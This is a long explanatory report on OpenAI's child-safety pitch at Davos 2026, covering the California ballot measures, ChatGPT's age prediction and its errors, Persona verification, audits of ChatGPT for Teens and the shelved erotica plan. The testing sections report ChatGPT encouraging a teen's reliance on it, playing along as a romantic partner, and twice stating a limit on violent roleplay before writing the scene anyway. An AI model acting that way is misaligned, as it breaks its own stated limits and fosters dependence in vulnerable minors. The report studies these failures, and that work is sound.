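"Safety is foundational for OpenAI," Lehane said. "Child safety is a major priority." He then listed four measures that the company was introducing: age verification, "under-18 models", parental controls and "prohibitions on companion-style bots ...". In the first sentence of its article, Business Today paraphrases him as calling the protection of children "a foundational priority", which combines his statement about safety in general with his slightly weaker one about children.

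The connection with Grok also came from Business Today. The headline placed Lehane's remarks "amid Grok outrage", and the article described the undressed images on X and the calls for regulation. It quoted nothing from Lehane about Grok, xAI or sexual images, and did not report whether either interviewer had asked him about them. If he had criticized OpenAI's rival, Business Today would very likely have included the remark, since the headline mentioned Grok.

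The four measures came out of the argument over chatbots and teenagers that had begun the previous summer, and OpenAI would have had much the same list to offer even if Grok had never generated images of people undressed.

### Global standards and India

Lehane also told Business Today that OpenAI supports global standards and works with AI safety institutes "in the US, UK, Japan, and elsewhere". These institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI models. In the quoted remarks, he did not name any standard or connect the institutes' work with children.

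On India, Lehane argued that AI "must reflect the society it serves" and that OpenAI had invested heavily in the country's languages and cultural contexts. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to care about India. In Business Today's *Davos WEF 2026* (2026), Lehane called it the company's second-largest consumer market after the United States and said it had grown 2.5 times in twelve months. OpenAI had been offering more powerful models there for free, and Lehane said it was testing advertisements to help pay for free access. "India is not a testing ground," he said. He did not say whether or when the protections for children would reach Indian users, and a California law would not have covered those users.

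Most of what Business Today published from the interview concerned the economy. In *Davos 2026* (2026), Lehane rejected the idea of an AI bubble and compared AI to electricity. "This is not social media," he said. "This is not crypto." He was talking about AI's economic value, so this doesn't contradict his remarks on children. But it is awkward for the ballot measure campaign, because James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, argued when he announced the measure that AI companies must not repeat what social media companies had done to children.

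### The Axios event

Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026) dates Lehane's appearance at Axios House, the outlet's venue in Davos, to the same Monday. The main news was that OpenAI expected to unveil its first device later in the year. According to Axios' *"You have to take control of your destiny" in today's AI world*, Lehane also explained the ballot measure. "What the proposal does is it creates age verification," he said, and anyone identified as under 18 would "get pushed to a model that's appropriate for someone under 18". He said it also provided parental controls and banned companion bots for children.

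These are the four items he gave Business Today, in the same order. He was most likely summarizing the ballot measure to the Indian interviewers too, but so briefly that listeners couldn't tell whether he was describing the law or the product.

Lehane said OpenAI wanted to take the proposal to the ballot, then to other states and abroad, and hoped for federal legislation. By September he was calling the state part of this plan "reverse federalism", in which several large states adopt similar rules that together become a national standard in practice, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). If the California proposal was to serve as a model, its wording mattered outside the state too.

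### Two rival ballot measures

In California, supporters of a proposed law can put it directly to voters if they collect enough signatures. About a week after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media and its allies filed the California Kids AI Safety Act, which reused much of the bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*.

The proposal went further than AB 1064. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), it would have sorted AI products for children into four levels of risk and kept those with "unacceptable risk" away from anyone under 18. That level included companion chatbots capable of encouraging a child to do harmful things and systems that assess a child's emotions outside a limited medical context. The chatbot rule was based on what a chatbot could do, a test the industry had fought in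 AB 1064. The Attorney General of California's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025), the official summary for voters, adds that products likely to be used by children would have needed risk labels.

OpenAI responded on 5 December with its own measure. Thomas Hiltachk, a Sacramento lawyer, filed it for the company, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025) set out the same duties as SB 243, which Newsom had already signed and was due to take effect on 1 January. They included the reminders every three hours, the suicide-prevention protocol and the extra protections for users whom a company "knows" to be minors.

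Since voters would have been approving rules that were already law, the main effects of OpenAI's measure lay in its closing provisions:

- The legislature could amend the law only by a two-thirds vote of each house, and only in ways that furthered the measure's purposes. An ordinary majority could no longer strengthen it.
- If voters approved both measures, the one with more votes would take effect and the other would be void. The clause mentioned the California Kids AI Safety Act by name.

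Hiltachk's text presented the measure as a defence of SB 243 against unnamed "opponents of AI" who had tried to block it. CalMatters reported that critics called the filing manipulative and said OpenAI had designed it to thwart stronger protections. That criticism is persuasive because the measure would have changed little else. But both OpenAI's measure and Common Sense Media's contained clauses that would void competing AI safety measures on the ballot, according to Ballotpedia (2025).

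### The merger of 9 January

On 8 January Hiltachk's law firm filed a joint text, and OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced it the next day as the Parents and Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author, and Steyer said, "We wrote this initiative to protect kids", but the joint measure was formally an amendment to OpenAI's initiative. In the covering letter in Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), the firm asked the state to replace the December wording with the new one. Hiltachk, who had filed the original for OpenAI, remained the official proponent.

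In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Lehane openly described how OpenAI benefited from the partnership. He said Common Sense Media has credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust is "incredibly important for the societal license to be able to operate". Steyer cited polls in which large majorities of California voters, regardless of party, wanted stronger protections. OpenAI therefore had reason to think it might lose a contest against a well-known children's charity.

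KQED also said that OpenAI lobbyists had "actively opposed" AB 1064. This is more direct evidence than lobbying records and trade-association membership, although the article doesn't describe what the lobbyists did.

The table shows how the three texts differed.

| | OpenAI, December | Common Sense Media, autumn | Joint measure, January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots for minors | Permitted, with reminders and a few safeguards | Banned if capable of specified harmful conduct | Permitted, with "reasonable measures" against specified conduct |
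| Independent audits | None | Required | Required every year |
| State penalties | None | $25,000 per violation | Up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information |
| Lawsuits by families | As under SB 243: actual damages or $1,000 per violation | New claims for up to three times actual damages, or $5,000 per violation up to $1 million per child | SB 243's claims only, with no right to sue over the new duties |
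| Phones in schools | No rule | Ban during school time | No rule |

Common Sense Media gave up a great deal in the joint measure. Besides the phone ban, CalMatters noted, it gave up a rule against minors using chatbots capable of erotic or sexually explicit conversation. OpenAI was planning at the time to allow erotica in ChatGPT for adults, so the rule might have forced it to keep teenagers off ChatGPT or build them a fully separate product.

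The loss of the new right to sue probably mattered most. Under Common Sense Media's original measure, a child who suffered actual harm, or the child's parents, could have claimed large sums from a company that broke the rules. Under the joint measure, only the attorney general could enforce the new duties. Families kept SB 243's narrower right to sue, and a child or parent could still bring an individual claim for actual harm under other state laws, such as those the Raine family's lawsuit relies on. But a parent could not have sued a company for failing to estimate a child's age, for example.

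OpenAI also made concessions from its December proposal, accepting annual audits, new limits on advertising and data, and a duty to work out which users were children. The joint measure still resolved the main dispute over AB 1064 in the industry's favour, because it would require companies to take reasonable precautions, not to make harmful conduct impossible.

Early news reports, including one by CalMatters, wrongly described the measure as an amendment to California's constitution, and Padilla objected to it partly for that reason. The joint text amended an ordinary statute, so the California Secretary of State's *Child Safety Requirements For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) set the requirement at 546,651 signatures, not the 874,641 that CalMatters gave. Padilla's concern that the law would be hard to change still had some basis, because the joint text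 kept the two-thirds rule from OpenAI's December filing. Critics soon raised the same point, as LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported.

### What the joint measure required

**Age assurance.** The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* applied to publicly available systems that mainly simulate human conversation, including ChatGPT. Companies had to use technology that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. They had to treat the estimate as the user's real age unless they had "actual knowledge" that it was wrong. If they could not determine an age range, they had to apply default safeguards. They could also use age information from an operating system or app store, or verify ages themselves.

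This was stronger than SB 243, because a company could no longer avoid the extra duties by never finding out how old its users were. But if its software classed a sixteen-year-old as an adult, the company could keep serving the adult version until it actually learned the user's real age. The text set no minimum accuracy for the software.

**Risks and harmful content.** The measure required companies to assess and reduce "child safety risks" each year, but limited these to foreseeable risks of "severe harm". Severe harm meant significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Depression, emotional dependence and sexual humiliation didn't count unless they led to a physical injury.

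Other clauses required companies to take reasonable steps against content that encouraged eating disorders or dangerous stunts, and against explicit sexual content unsuitable for a child's stage of development. Companies also had to alert a linked parent by default if a child seemed at material risk of severe harm, unless there was good reason to think the alert would not be in the child's interest.

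The rules on romance and dependency required the chatbot to remind children regularly that it was AI. Companies also had to take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be conscious, isolating children from family and friends, encouraging them to keep secrets from their parents, discouraging breaks, or asking for purchases to keep a relationship going.

The rule on romantic roleplay was narrower than its sponsors suggested. Common Sense Media's announcement said the measure would prevent AI systems from simulating romantic relationships with children. The text covered such roleplay only if it was sexually explicit, told the child to engage in sexual conduct, or materially interfered with real relationships. A chatbot that played a fourteen-year-old's affectionate boyfriend could have complied, at least until someone showed that the child's real relationships had suffered.

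The measure's section on parental controls required companies to let parents set time limits, control the chatbot's memory, decide whether the company could train on their child's data, and disable access for children under 13. OpenAI had already launched the first three in September. It also let parents turn off image generation, which the measure did not require. For the most part, this section would have required little new work from OpenAI and made its competitors add controls that OpenAI already had.

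The measure banned "child-targeted advertising", but it used the definition from California's privacy law, which covers advertising based on a person's activity across other companies' sites and services. Under that definition, a company could apparently still show a teenager advertisements based on the teenager's conversations with its own chatbot. This mattered to OpenAI, which planned to test advertisements in ChatGPT. Rivals in Davos criticized that plan the same week, as Sources reported.

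The rule on selling data was a clearer advance. California already required consent before a business sold or shared the personal information of anyone under 16, with the consent coming from a parent for children under 13, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026). The measure required a parent's verifiable consent for everyone under 18. It also gave parents a setting to control training on children's conversations, whereas Common Sense Media's original would have prohibited such training without consent.

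The measure would have required companies to pay for an independent audit each year and send the report to the attorney general. Auditors would have had to use test accounts to check the chatbot's actual output, so a company could not pass on its written policies alone. The full reports would have stayed confidential, and the public would have seen only high-level summaries and an annual overview of the industry.

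The penalties are hard to assess because the text didn't define what counted as one violation. If each affected child counted as one, a missing safeguard that affected 100,000 teenagers could have cost a company up to $100 million. If the missing safeguard counted as a single violation, the maximum was $1,000, or $10,000 if the company acted wilfully.

### Lehane's four items

All four items protect children who use a chatbot. Only parental controls have even a small effect on sexual images of other people.

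| Lehane's item | In ChatGPT on 19 January | In the ballot measure |
|---|---|---|
| Age verification | Age prediction, in early rollout | Age estimation required, verification optional |
| Under-18 models | A restricted version, for teenagers OpenAI could identify | Safeguards required, but no separate model |
| Parental controls | Live since September 2025 | Required |
| Ban on companion-style bots for children | Less romantic roleplay for teenagers | Limits on certain conduct, but no ban |

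OpenAI was rolling out age prediction, which estimates a person's age from how they use their account, so "age verification" was the wrong name for it. Verification requires evidence of age, such as an identity document. The ballot measure also required only an estimate. Verification intrudes more on users' privacy, but estimates are wrong more often. Google had also begun testing software in 2025 that estimated users' ages from signals such as search history and YouTube viewing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers*.

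The **under-18 models** were meant to change how the product responds when OpenAI identifies a user as a minor. OpenAI had described stricter rules for its existing models, including the Under-18 Principles of December, although the term suggests a separate AI system built for teenagers. The rules already applied to teenagers whom OpenAI could identify, and age prediction would extend them to others. The restrictions on self-harm content and sexual roleplay address the dangers that the attorneys general had raised in August and that the Raine family alleges.

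**Parental controls** were the most solid item on the list because OpenAI had introduced them nearly four months earlier. They have a small effect on sexual images of other people because parents can turn off image generation on a teenager's account.

Lehane's fourth item, the prohibitions on companion-style bots for children, is inaccurate. The joint measure regulated how companies could make conversational AI systems, expressly including companion chatbots, available to children. Its drafters therefore assumed that children would go on using them. Common Sense Media was more careful. Its announcement said that companion chatbots "are not safe for anyone under 18" but claimed only "strict limitations" on their use.

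Lehane may have meant those limitations, since "prohibitions" could loosely describe a list of forbidden behaviours. But Axios reported the same day that the measure "bans companion bots for kids", so the stronger claim was probably not a slip in one interview. Common Sense Media's original proposal came closest to a ban, and OpenAI had filed a rival measure that would have voided it.

A real ban on companion chatbots for children would have created a serious problem for OpenAI. The joint measure kept SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot as a system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. ChatGPT plausibly fits that definition, since it can remember its users and some of them confide in it. If it does, the ban would have applied to teenagers' use of ChatGPT, which OpenAI was not proposing to ban.

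### The people in the pictures

Nothing on Lehane's list would have helped most of the women and children whom Grok's users undressed in images, because all four items leave adults' accounts unchanged. The ballot measure would not have helped them either. It defined a "user" as the person who creates, owns or controls an account, and its content rules applied to what a chatbot generated for child users. The incidents people could report included "explicit sexual content directed at children", which refers to what a child sees rather than whom an image depicts. The rules would have covered a teenager who asked for an explicit fake of a classmate, because the teenager would be a child user receiving sexual content, but a bikini picture would probably not have been explicit enough to count.

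Common Sense Media's original proposal came slightly closer, because it treated AI systems that scraped children's faces from the internet without a parent's consent as an unacceptable risk. But it only barred companies from offering such products to people under 18, so it too left adults free to use them.

The omission from the ballot measure has a reasonable explanation. The sponsors wrote the measure about chatbots and their young users, and California had separate laws on sexual deepfakes and CSAM, which Bonta had cited against xAI three days before Lehane spoke. But Lehane's list still didn't address the Grok scandal. To do that, he would have had to explain what OpenAI blocked its own image generator from making, how well those blocks worked, and what a person could do about a picture that got through.

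OpenAI added part of this to its message for India within weeks. Its Teen Safety Blueprint for India, released shortly before the country's AI summit in February, covered the prevention of AI-generated CSAM as well as age-aware behaviour and parental controls, according to Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI details safeguards for teens in India*.

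## How ChatGPT's age prediction works and how often it errs

Most of the protections Lehane listed work only if OpenAI knows a user is under 18. Children often lie about their age online, so OpenAI built software to estimate it. The software can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor, and OpenAI has not published a rate for either error. The best-known figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which said the system had at one point classed about 12 percent of minors as adults.

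### From the plan to the rollout

OpenAI set out the plan in two posts on 16 September 2025, three weeks after the Raine family sued. Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, wrote that the company's principles conflicted and that for teenagers it would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. This required telling teenagers from adults. He expected to ask some users for identity documents, which he called "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one.

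In the second post, *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI promised to use the under-18 version whenever it was not confident of someone's age. It also conceded that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age". Until the system was ready, OpenAI considered parental controls the most reliable tool for families.

The wider rollout on consumer plans began on 20 January 2026, the day after Lehane's interview. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) presented the system as protection for teenagers and as a way to "treat adults like adults", which at the time included a plan to allow them erotica.

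OpenAI said the EU would follow "in the coming weeks". Its *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots*, published after the launch, still promised the system there "soon". OpenAI's current help page gives no EU launch date but makes no exception for the EU. The system had most likely reached the EU by August, because that month's rollout of ChatGPT for Teens was global and relied on age prediction.

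### How ChatGPT sorts accounts

A user who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into the under-18 version. For other accounts, a model combines several signals:

- how long the account has existed
- the times of day when the person is usually active
- patterns of use over time
- the age the person gave
- the general topics the person discusses

The last signal, the topics people discuss, appears in OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, but not in the January announcement. The announcement introduced its list of signals with "including", so the model may have used topics from the start. Using topics matters for privacy because the software has to draw on what people discuss as well as when they log in. OpenAI has not explained how much weight it gives each signal.

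If the model estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT automatically applies much the same content limits that parental controls had applied to teenagers' linked accounts since September. OpenAI's January announcement also listed depictions of self-harm, unhealthy dieting and body shaming among the restricted content. OpenAI says it does not show advertisements in these accounts.

The model can revise its prediction, so ChatGPT may move a person to the teen version after months on the adult one. The account stays active, and the person gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

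OpenAI has promised to choose the safer version when it has "incomplete information". Applied strictly, this would put every new user in the teen version until the system had learned more, because a new account has no history to analyse. But in tests that Common Sense Media's researchers ran in September 2026, accounts registered to 19-year-olds got the adult version without any check. OpenAI seems to accept the stated age as a starting point.

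### Persona and the privacy objections

Adults placed in the teen version can appeal through Persona, an identity-verification company. In January OpenAI described this check as a selfie, but according to its current help page, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a photograph of a government identity document, or both, depending on the country. With a document, Persona reads the date of birth and checks that the selfie matches the photograph. With only a selfie, it presumably has to estimate age from the face, so the appeal may also depend on an estimate.

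Italy has had stricter rules. Console & PC Gaming reported that, under an early version of the help page, Italian users had 60 days after a prompt to verify their age before losing certain features. The current page says only that some users may see a required verification notice with a deadline, and that Persona may ask Italians for both a selfie and a document.

OpenAI says Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days of verification. OpenAI doesn't receive either one, but it does receive and store a date of birth or an estimated age, and the help page sets no deletion date for that information. The seven-day limit probably depends on OpenAI's instructions to Persona. *We need to talk about org verification*, a developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum, quoted a Persona policy that allowed the company to keep face-scan data for up to three years, subject to the client's instructions.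 The complaint was about checks on developers, not age checks on ChatGPT users.

OpenAI also stops running age prediction on an account once the user verifies their age. People who don't want software to analyse their habits can avoid it by giving another company an image of their face or an identity document. They can instead email OpenAI an objection.

Adults began complaining as soon as the system spread. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described paying subscribers stuck in the teen version and quoted one Reddit user as saying, "Great way to force people to upload selfies." Another threatened to cancel a subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) noted on launch day that YouTube had already had the same problem with a similar system. These complaints show that the system mistakes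 some adults for teens but not how often, since people it classifies correctly have no reason to post about it.

In February 2026, researchers found 2,456 files of Persona's code on a publicly accessible server authorized for US government use. The code described 269 kinds of check, including age checks, facial recognition against watchlists and searches for negative news coverage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told Gioino that the code was a readable form of what already ran on people's devices, and that clients didn't necessarily need every check (*Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, 2026). Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* reports that Persona also said the domain held "zero customer data".

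If Persona is right, the incident exposed no ChatGPT user's selfie or document. The existence of a watchlist check also doesn't mean that OpenAI used it to establish ages. But there is good reason to worry about handing documents to contractors. In 2025 hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the chat platform Discord through one of its contractors.

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) advises against taking high-stakes action solely because a user's conversations suggest they are a minor, and recommends keeping human review available for uncertain cases. Moving an adult to a more restricted chatbot is a fairly mild consequence, so OpenAI can reasonably automate that step. The argument for human review is stronger when someone appeals and Persona's automated check can't confirm their age.

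### The two errors

Age-prediction software typically scores how likely each account's user is to be a minor, and the company treats users who score above a chosen cutoff as minors. A lower cutoff catches more minors but also puts more adults in the teen version. OpenAI has not disclosed its cutoff.

Some of these mistakes will persist no matter how long the system monitors an account. The blog Educated Guesswork distinguishes random errors in age checks from deterministic ones, which tend to recur for the same person. A seventeen-year-old who uses ChatGPT at an evening job may repeatedly be mistaken for an adult, and a thirty-year-old algebra teacher for a pupil.

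The Wall Street Journal's 12 percent figure refers to minors misclassified as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* gives it as the error rate "at one point", and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says the rate was about 12 percent "at times". Both also cite the Journal's estimate that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, 12 percent of whom would be about 12 million.

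That number gives a rough sense of scale and is not a count of minors who were using the adult version. Neither account explains how OpenAI measured the error or whether the test included teenagers who had given their real age. Teenagers who give their real age don't need a prediction, so the total would be smaller if the rate applied only to the others. But the system may err more than 12 percent of the time with teenagers who claim to be adults, because their false stated age is one of the signals it uses.

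OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof. The second claim is true, but the first is difficult to check because neither account of the reply names a standard or gives a competitor's rate. There is an international standard for age assurance, ISO/IEC 27566-1. One of its purposes is to settle the field's vocabulary, according to Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's*.

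Error rates in related work vary so widely that meeting the industry's level could mean almost any error rate. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on recordings of children under 13. The models classed the children as over 13 in 2.5 to 42.5 percent of responses. These rates can't stand in for OpenAI's, because estimating age from a voice is a different task from estimating it from an account's history.

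The number of adults the system misclassifies as minors is still missing. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in January, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. Subtracting 100 million minors leaves some 700 million adults, so each percentage point of error affects about seven million adults but only one million minors. The table shows how many people might be misclassified at three cutoffs. The 12 percent rate comes from the Journal, and the other rates are hypothetical.

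| Cutoff | Minors passed as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 12% (12 million) | 2% (14 million) |
| Stricter | 6% (6 million) | 5% (35 million) |
| Strictest | 2% (2 million) | 15% (105 million) |

In this example, moving from the loose cutoff to the stricter one would protect six million more minors and misplace 21 million more adults. The next step would protect only four million more minors and misplace 70 million more adults. A company could still decide to take that step, since an adult can appeal and a child in the wrong version may be seriously harmed. But it would irritate many paying customers and send far more selfies to Persona.

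OpenAI's announcements and help page give no error rates for age prediction, such as the share of minors it misses or the share of adults it classifies as minors. They also omit results by age or country and the number of successful appeals. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detected teenagers who gave a false age or used ChatGPT without logging in.

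OpenAI began publishing under-18 evaluations in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. The evaluations measure how models respond to teenagers in difficult cases involving self-harm, eating disorders, violence, restricted goods and sexual content. They are useful for judging the teen version's answers, but they don't measure how many teenagers get that version.

### What ChatGPT for Teens added

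On 18 August 2026, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's under-18 experience and renamed it ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the company expected to finish the global rollout within two weeks. Teenagers didn't need a new account. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, explains in its own *ChatGPT for Teens* that the product is a set of instructions, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT switches on for teenagers' accounts, not a separate app or model.

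Many of the new features concern schoolwork. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders that steer teenagers towards Study Mode, which offers hints and questions, when they seem to want a finished assignment. Parents or teenagers can also set Study Hours, when new chats start in that mode. The other schoolwork features are quizzes and interactive diagrams.

The other changes aim to make the chatbot seem less like a person. Under the revised rules, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. OpenAI's head of youth and families, Lauren Jonas, said the model "shouldn't call itself a friend". These rules are stricter than January's ballot measure, which would have allowed some affectionate roleplay. OpenAI also promised more break reminders, warnings before teenagers upload sensitive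 images, and alerts to linked parents about eating disorders. Those alerts arrived on 10 September, more than three weeks after the announcement.

### Tests of whether ChatGPT recognizes children

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an early audit, suggested that chatbots could often recognize a child but did nothing about it. Between December 2025 and January 2026, researchers ran 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT and four rivals. They wrote messages in the style of children aged 5 to 11, who aren't supposed to use these services without a parent's consent, and in most cases not even with it. None of the chatbots blocked these simulated children, though they estimated age with 93 to 99 percent accuracy when the messages gave an age or school grade. With indirect clues, such as homework or favourite TV programmes, accuracy rose from 19 to 42 percent as the conversation went on.

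The researchers collected most of their data before OpenAI's wider rollout and did not study teenagers in detail, so the audit doesn't settle how well age prediction works. It does distinguish between what a chatbot infers about a user and how the account is classified. A chatbot can work out from a conversation that it is talking to a child while the software that controls the account leaves the child in the adult version.

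The Youth AI Safety Institute found the same gap eight months later. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and used them as young teenagers would. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. Eventually they wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI did not move any of the accounts to the teen version or ask the testers to verify their age.

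Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, argues that seven days is a long time to leave a child without the protections. OpenAI's model might need longer, since patterns of use take time to emerge. One message in which a user claims to be 13 should not necessarily decide the matter, because adults write stories and test chatbots on their children's behalf. But repeated statements of age, backed by a week of consistent clues, should at least have made the system's estimate uncertain, and OpenAI had promised to choose the teen version in that case.

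The test can't yield an error rate, because the Institute used only a handful of accounts, all in the San Francisco Bay Area. But the results fit poorly with the idea that any given teenager has only a 12 percent chance of being missed. At that rate, even three independent accounts would all be missed less than once in 500 tries. The most likely explanation is that the system misses teenagers who claim to be adults much more often than it misses minors overall, at least in their first week.

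### Tests of the protections themselves

In November 2025, before age prediction, testers from the Family Online Safety Institute called ChatGPT's account protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent", according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran a much larger test on accounts registered to teenagers, sending more than 4,000 prompts in all before and after the August launch. It rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep them off it until the protections worked.

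The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of products it evaluates. Its parent organization had also partnered with OpenAI on the ballot measure. Neither connection seems to have made the rating more lenient.

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, but it sometimes played along when a tester addressed it as a partner, such as by asking, "Are you cheating on me?" It generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. It was less reliable at refusing violent roleplay, and twice stated a limit but then wrote the scene anyway.

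To test crisis support, psychiatrists picked 201 prompts that called for a hotline, a professional or another medical resource. Testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch.

| What the response did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of the three kinds of resource | 77% | 74% |
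| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77 to 74 percent amounts to about six responses and could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell by more, about 20 responses, and their share on prompts about suicide and self-harm dropped from 88 to 77 percent. The Institute acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen features may not be the cause. ChatGPT still failed to give a needed resource about a quarter of the time.

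Parental alerts did worse. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts, then explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert. Four alerts arrived during the wider testing, which lasted weeks. Two of these, sent before the launch, came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure.

OpenAI told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and updated its help page to say so. This delay could explain some of the missing alerts, but not all, because several test accounts had been linked for longer. The Institute concluded that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, not on how serious one conversation is. That is a plausible guess based on four alerts, but OpenAI has not published what triggers them.

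The study features were easy to avoid. During Study Hours, a teenager could delete the "@study" label from a message and get ordinary answers, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it. A teenager could also bypass Quiet Hours, when parents make ChatGPT unavailable, by changing the device's time zone. Testers saw two break reminders across nearly 2,000 prompts.

The new rules against acting like a friend made little difference in the test conversations. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me," both before and after the launch. The Institute did not test image generation, so its results don't show whether a teenager could use ChatGPT to make a sexual picture of a classmate.

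## The plan for erotica in ChatGPT and its end in March 2026

While Lehane was promoting child safety at Davos, OpenAI was preparing to let adults have sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT. Altman had promised the feature, later known as adult mode, in October 2025. It depended on age prediction, which OpenAI was also presenting as a protection for teenagers. OpenAI postponed the feature at least twice and shelved it indefinitely in late March 2026.

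### Altman's promise

OpenAI had been considering whether to allow sexual content since at least May 2024, when it published draft rules for model behaviour that raised the possibility of allowing erotica in "age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the draft, wanted a public discussion of whether OpenAI should always ban erotic text and nude images, but said deepfakes were "out of the question, period" (Michigan Public, 2024). In February 2025 OpenAI loosened its Model Spec to permit written erotica in some contexts (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*).

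That August, Altman still spoke of OpenAI's restraint with pride. When asked on a podcast to name a product that would have raised revenue but conflicted with OpenAI's mission, he said the company hadn't "put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet" (O'Brien, 2025, *Dating chatbot expert*).

Altman described the principle behind adult mode in his September post about teenagers. He wrote that OpenAI used the phrase "Treat our adult users like adults" internally to describe giving people as much freedom as possible without causing harm. For example, he wrote, ChatGPT should not flirt much by default but should do so if an adult asks. It should not flirt with teenagers even if they ask.

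On 14 October he went further and promised "erotica for verified adults" around December. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes his explanation that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of mental health concerns. He said the company could now relax the restrictions because it had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". That was optimistic, since in OpenAI's own tests that autumn the retrained model still failed to respond as the company wanted in about 9 percent of suicidal conversations.

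Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 the day before Altman's post. OpenAI had introduced a new advisory council on well-being a few hours before the post, and Altman had not warned his staff about the promise, according to The Decoder. Critics included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, Fortune (2025) reported. Cuban argued that parents would not trust OpenAI's age filters. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to society's treatment of R-rated films.

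OpenAI was also spending more than it earned, and Zilan Qian, a researcher at Oxford University's China Policy Lab, told O'Brien that erotica would bring "quick money". Qian had counted about 29 million active users of chatbots built for romantic or sexual relationships. Altman had written in the October post that ChatGPT should act like a friend only if the user wanted it, "not because we are usage-maxxing". But The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, says he also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue.

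### Why age prediction had to come first

OpenAI needed to know which users were adults before it could loosen ChatGPT's limits on sexual content for them. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told reporters on 11 December that adult mode would now arrive in the first quarter of 2026, and that the company wanted to get better at age prediction first (Peters, 2025, *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026*).

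Adult mode would have made the system's mistakes more serious. When the software misclassifies a fifteen-year-old as an adult, ChatGPT still restricts erotica, but under adult mode the same mistake would have given the teenager access to sexual conversations. An error rate that was tolerable before might therefore be unacceptable with adult mode, which is the main reason the Journal's figure of about 12 percent of minors misclassified drew attention.

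OpenAI could have reduced the risk by asking everyone who wanted erotica for a selfie or an identity document. Altman's phrase "verified adults" suggested that it would. But the company told Nolan that it would rely on age prediction, with proof of age as a fallback when it was unsure whether a user was an adult. This implies that anyone the software confidently classed as an adult would not have needed to prove their age. If so, "verified" was as loose a description as "age verification", the term Lehane later used at Davos.

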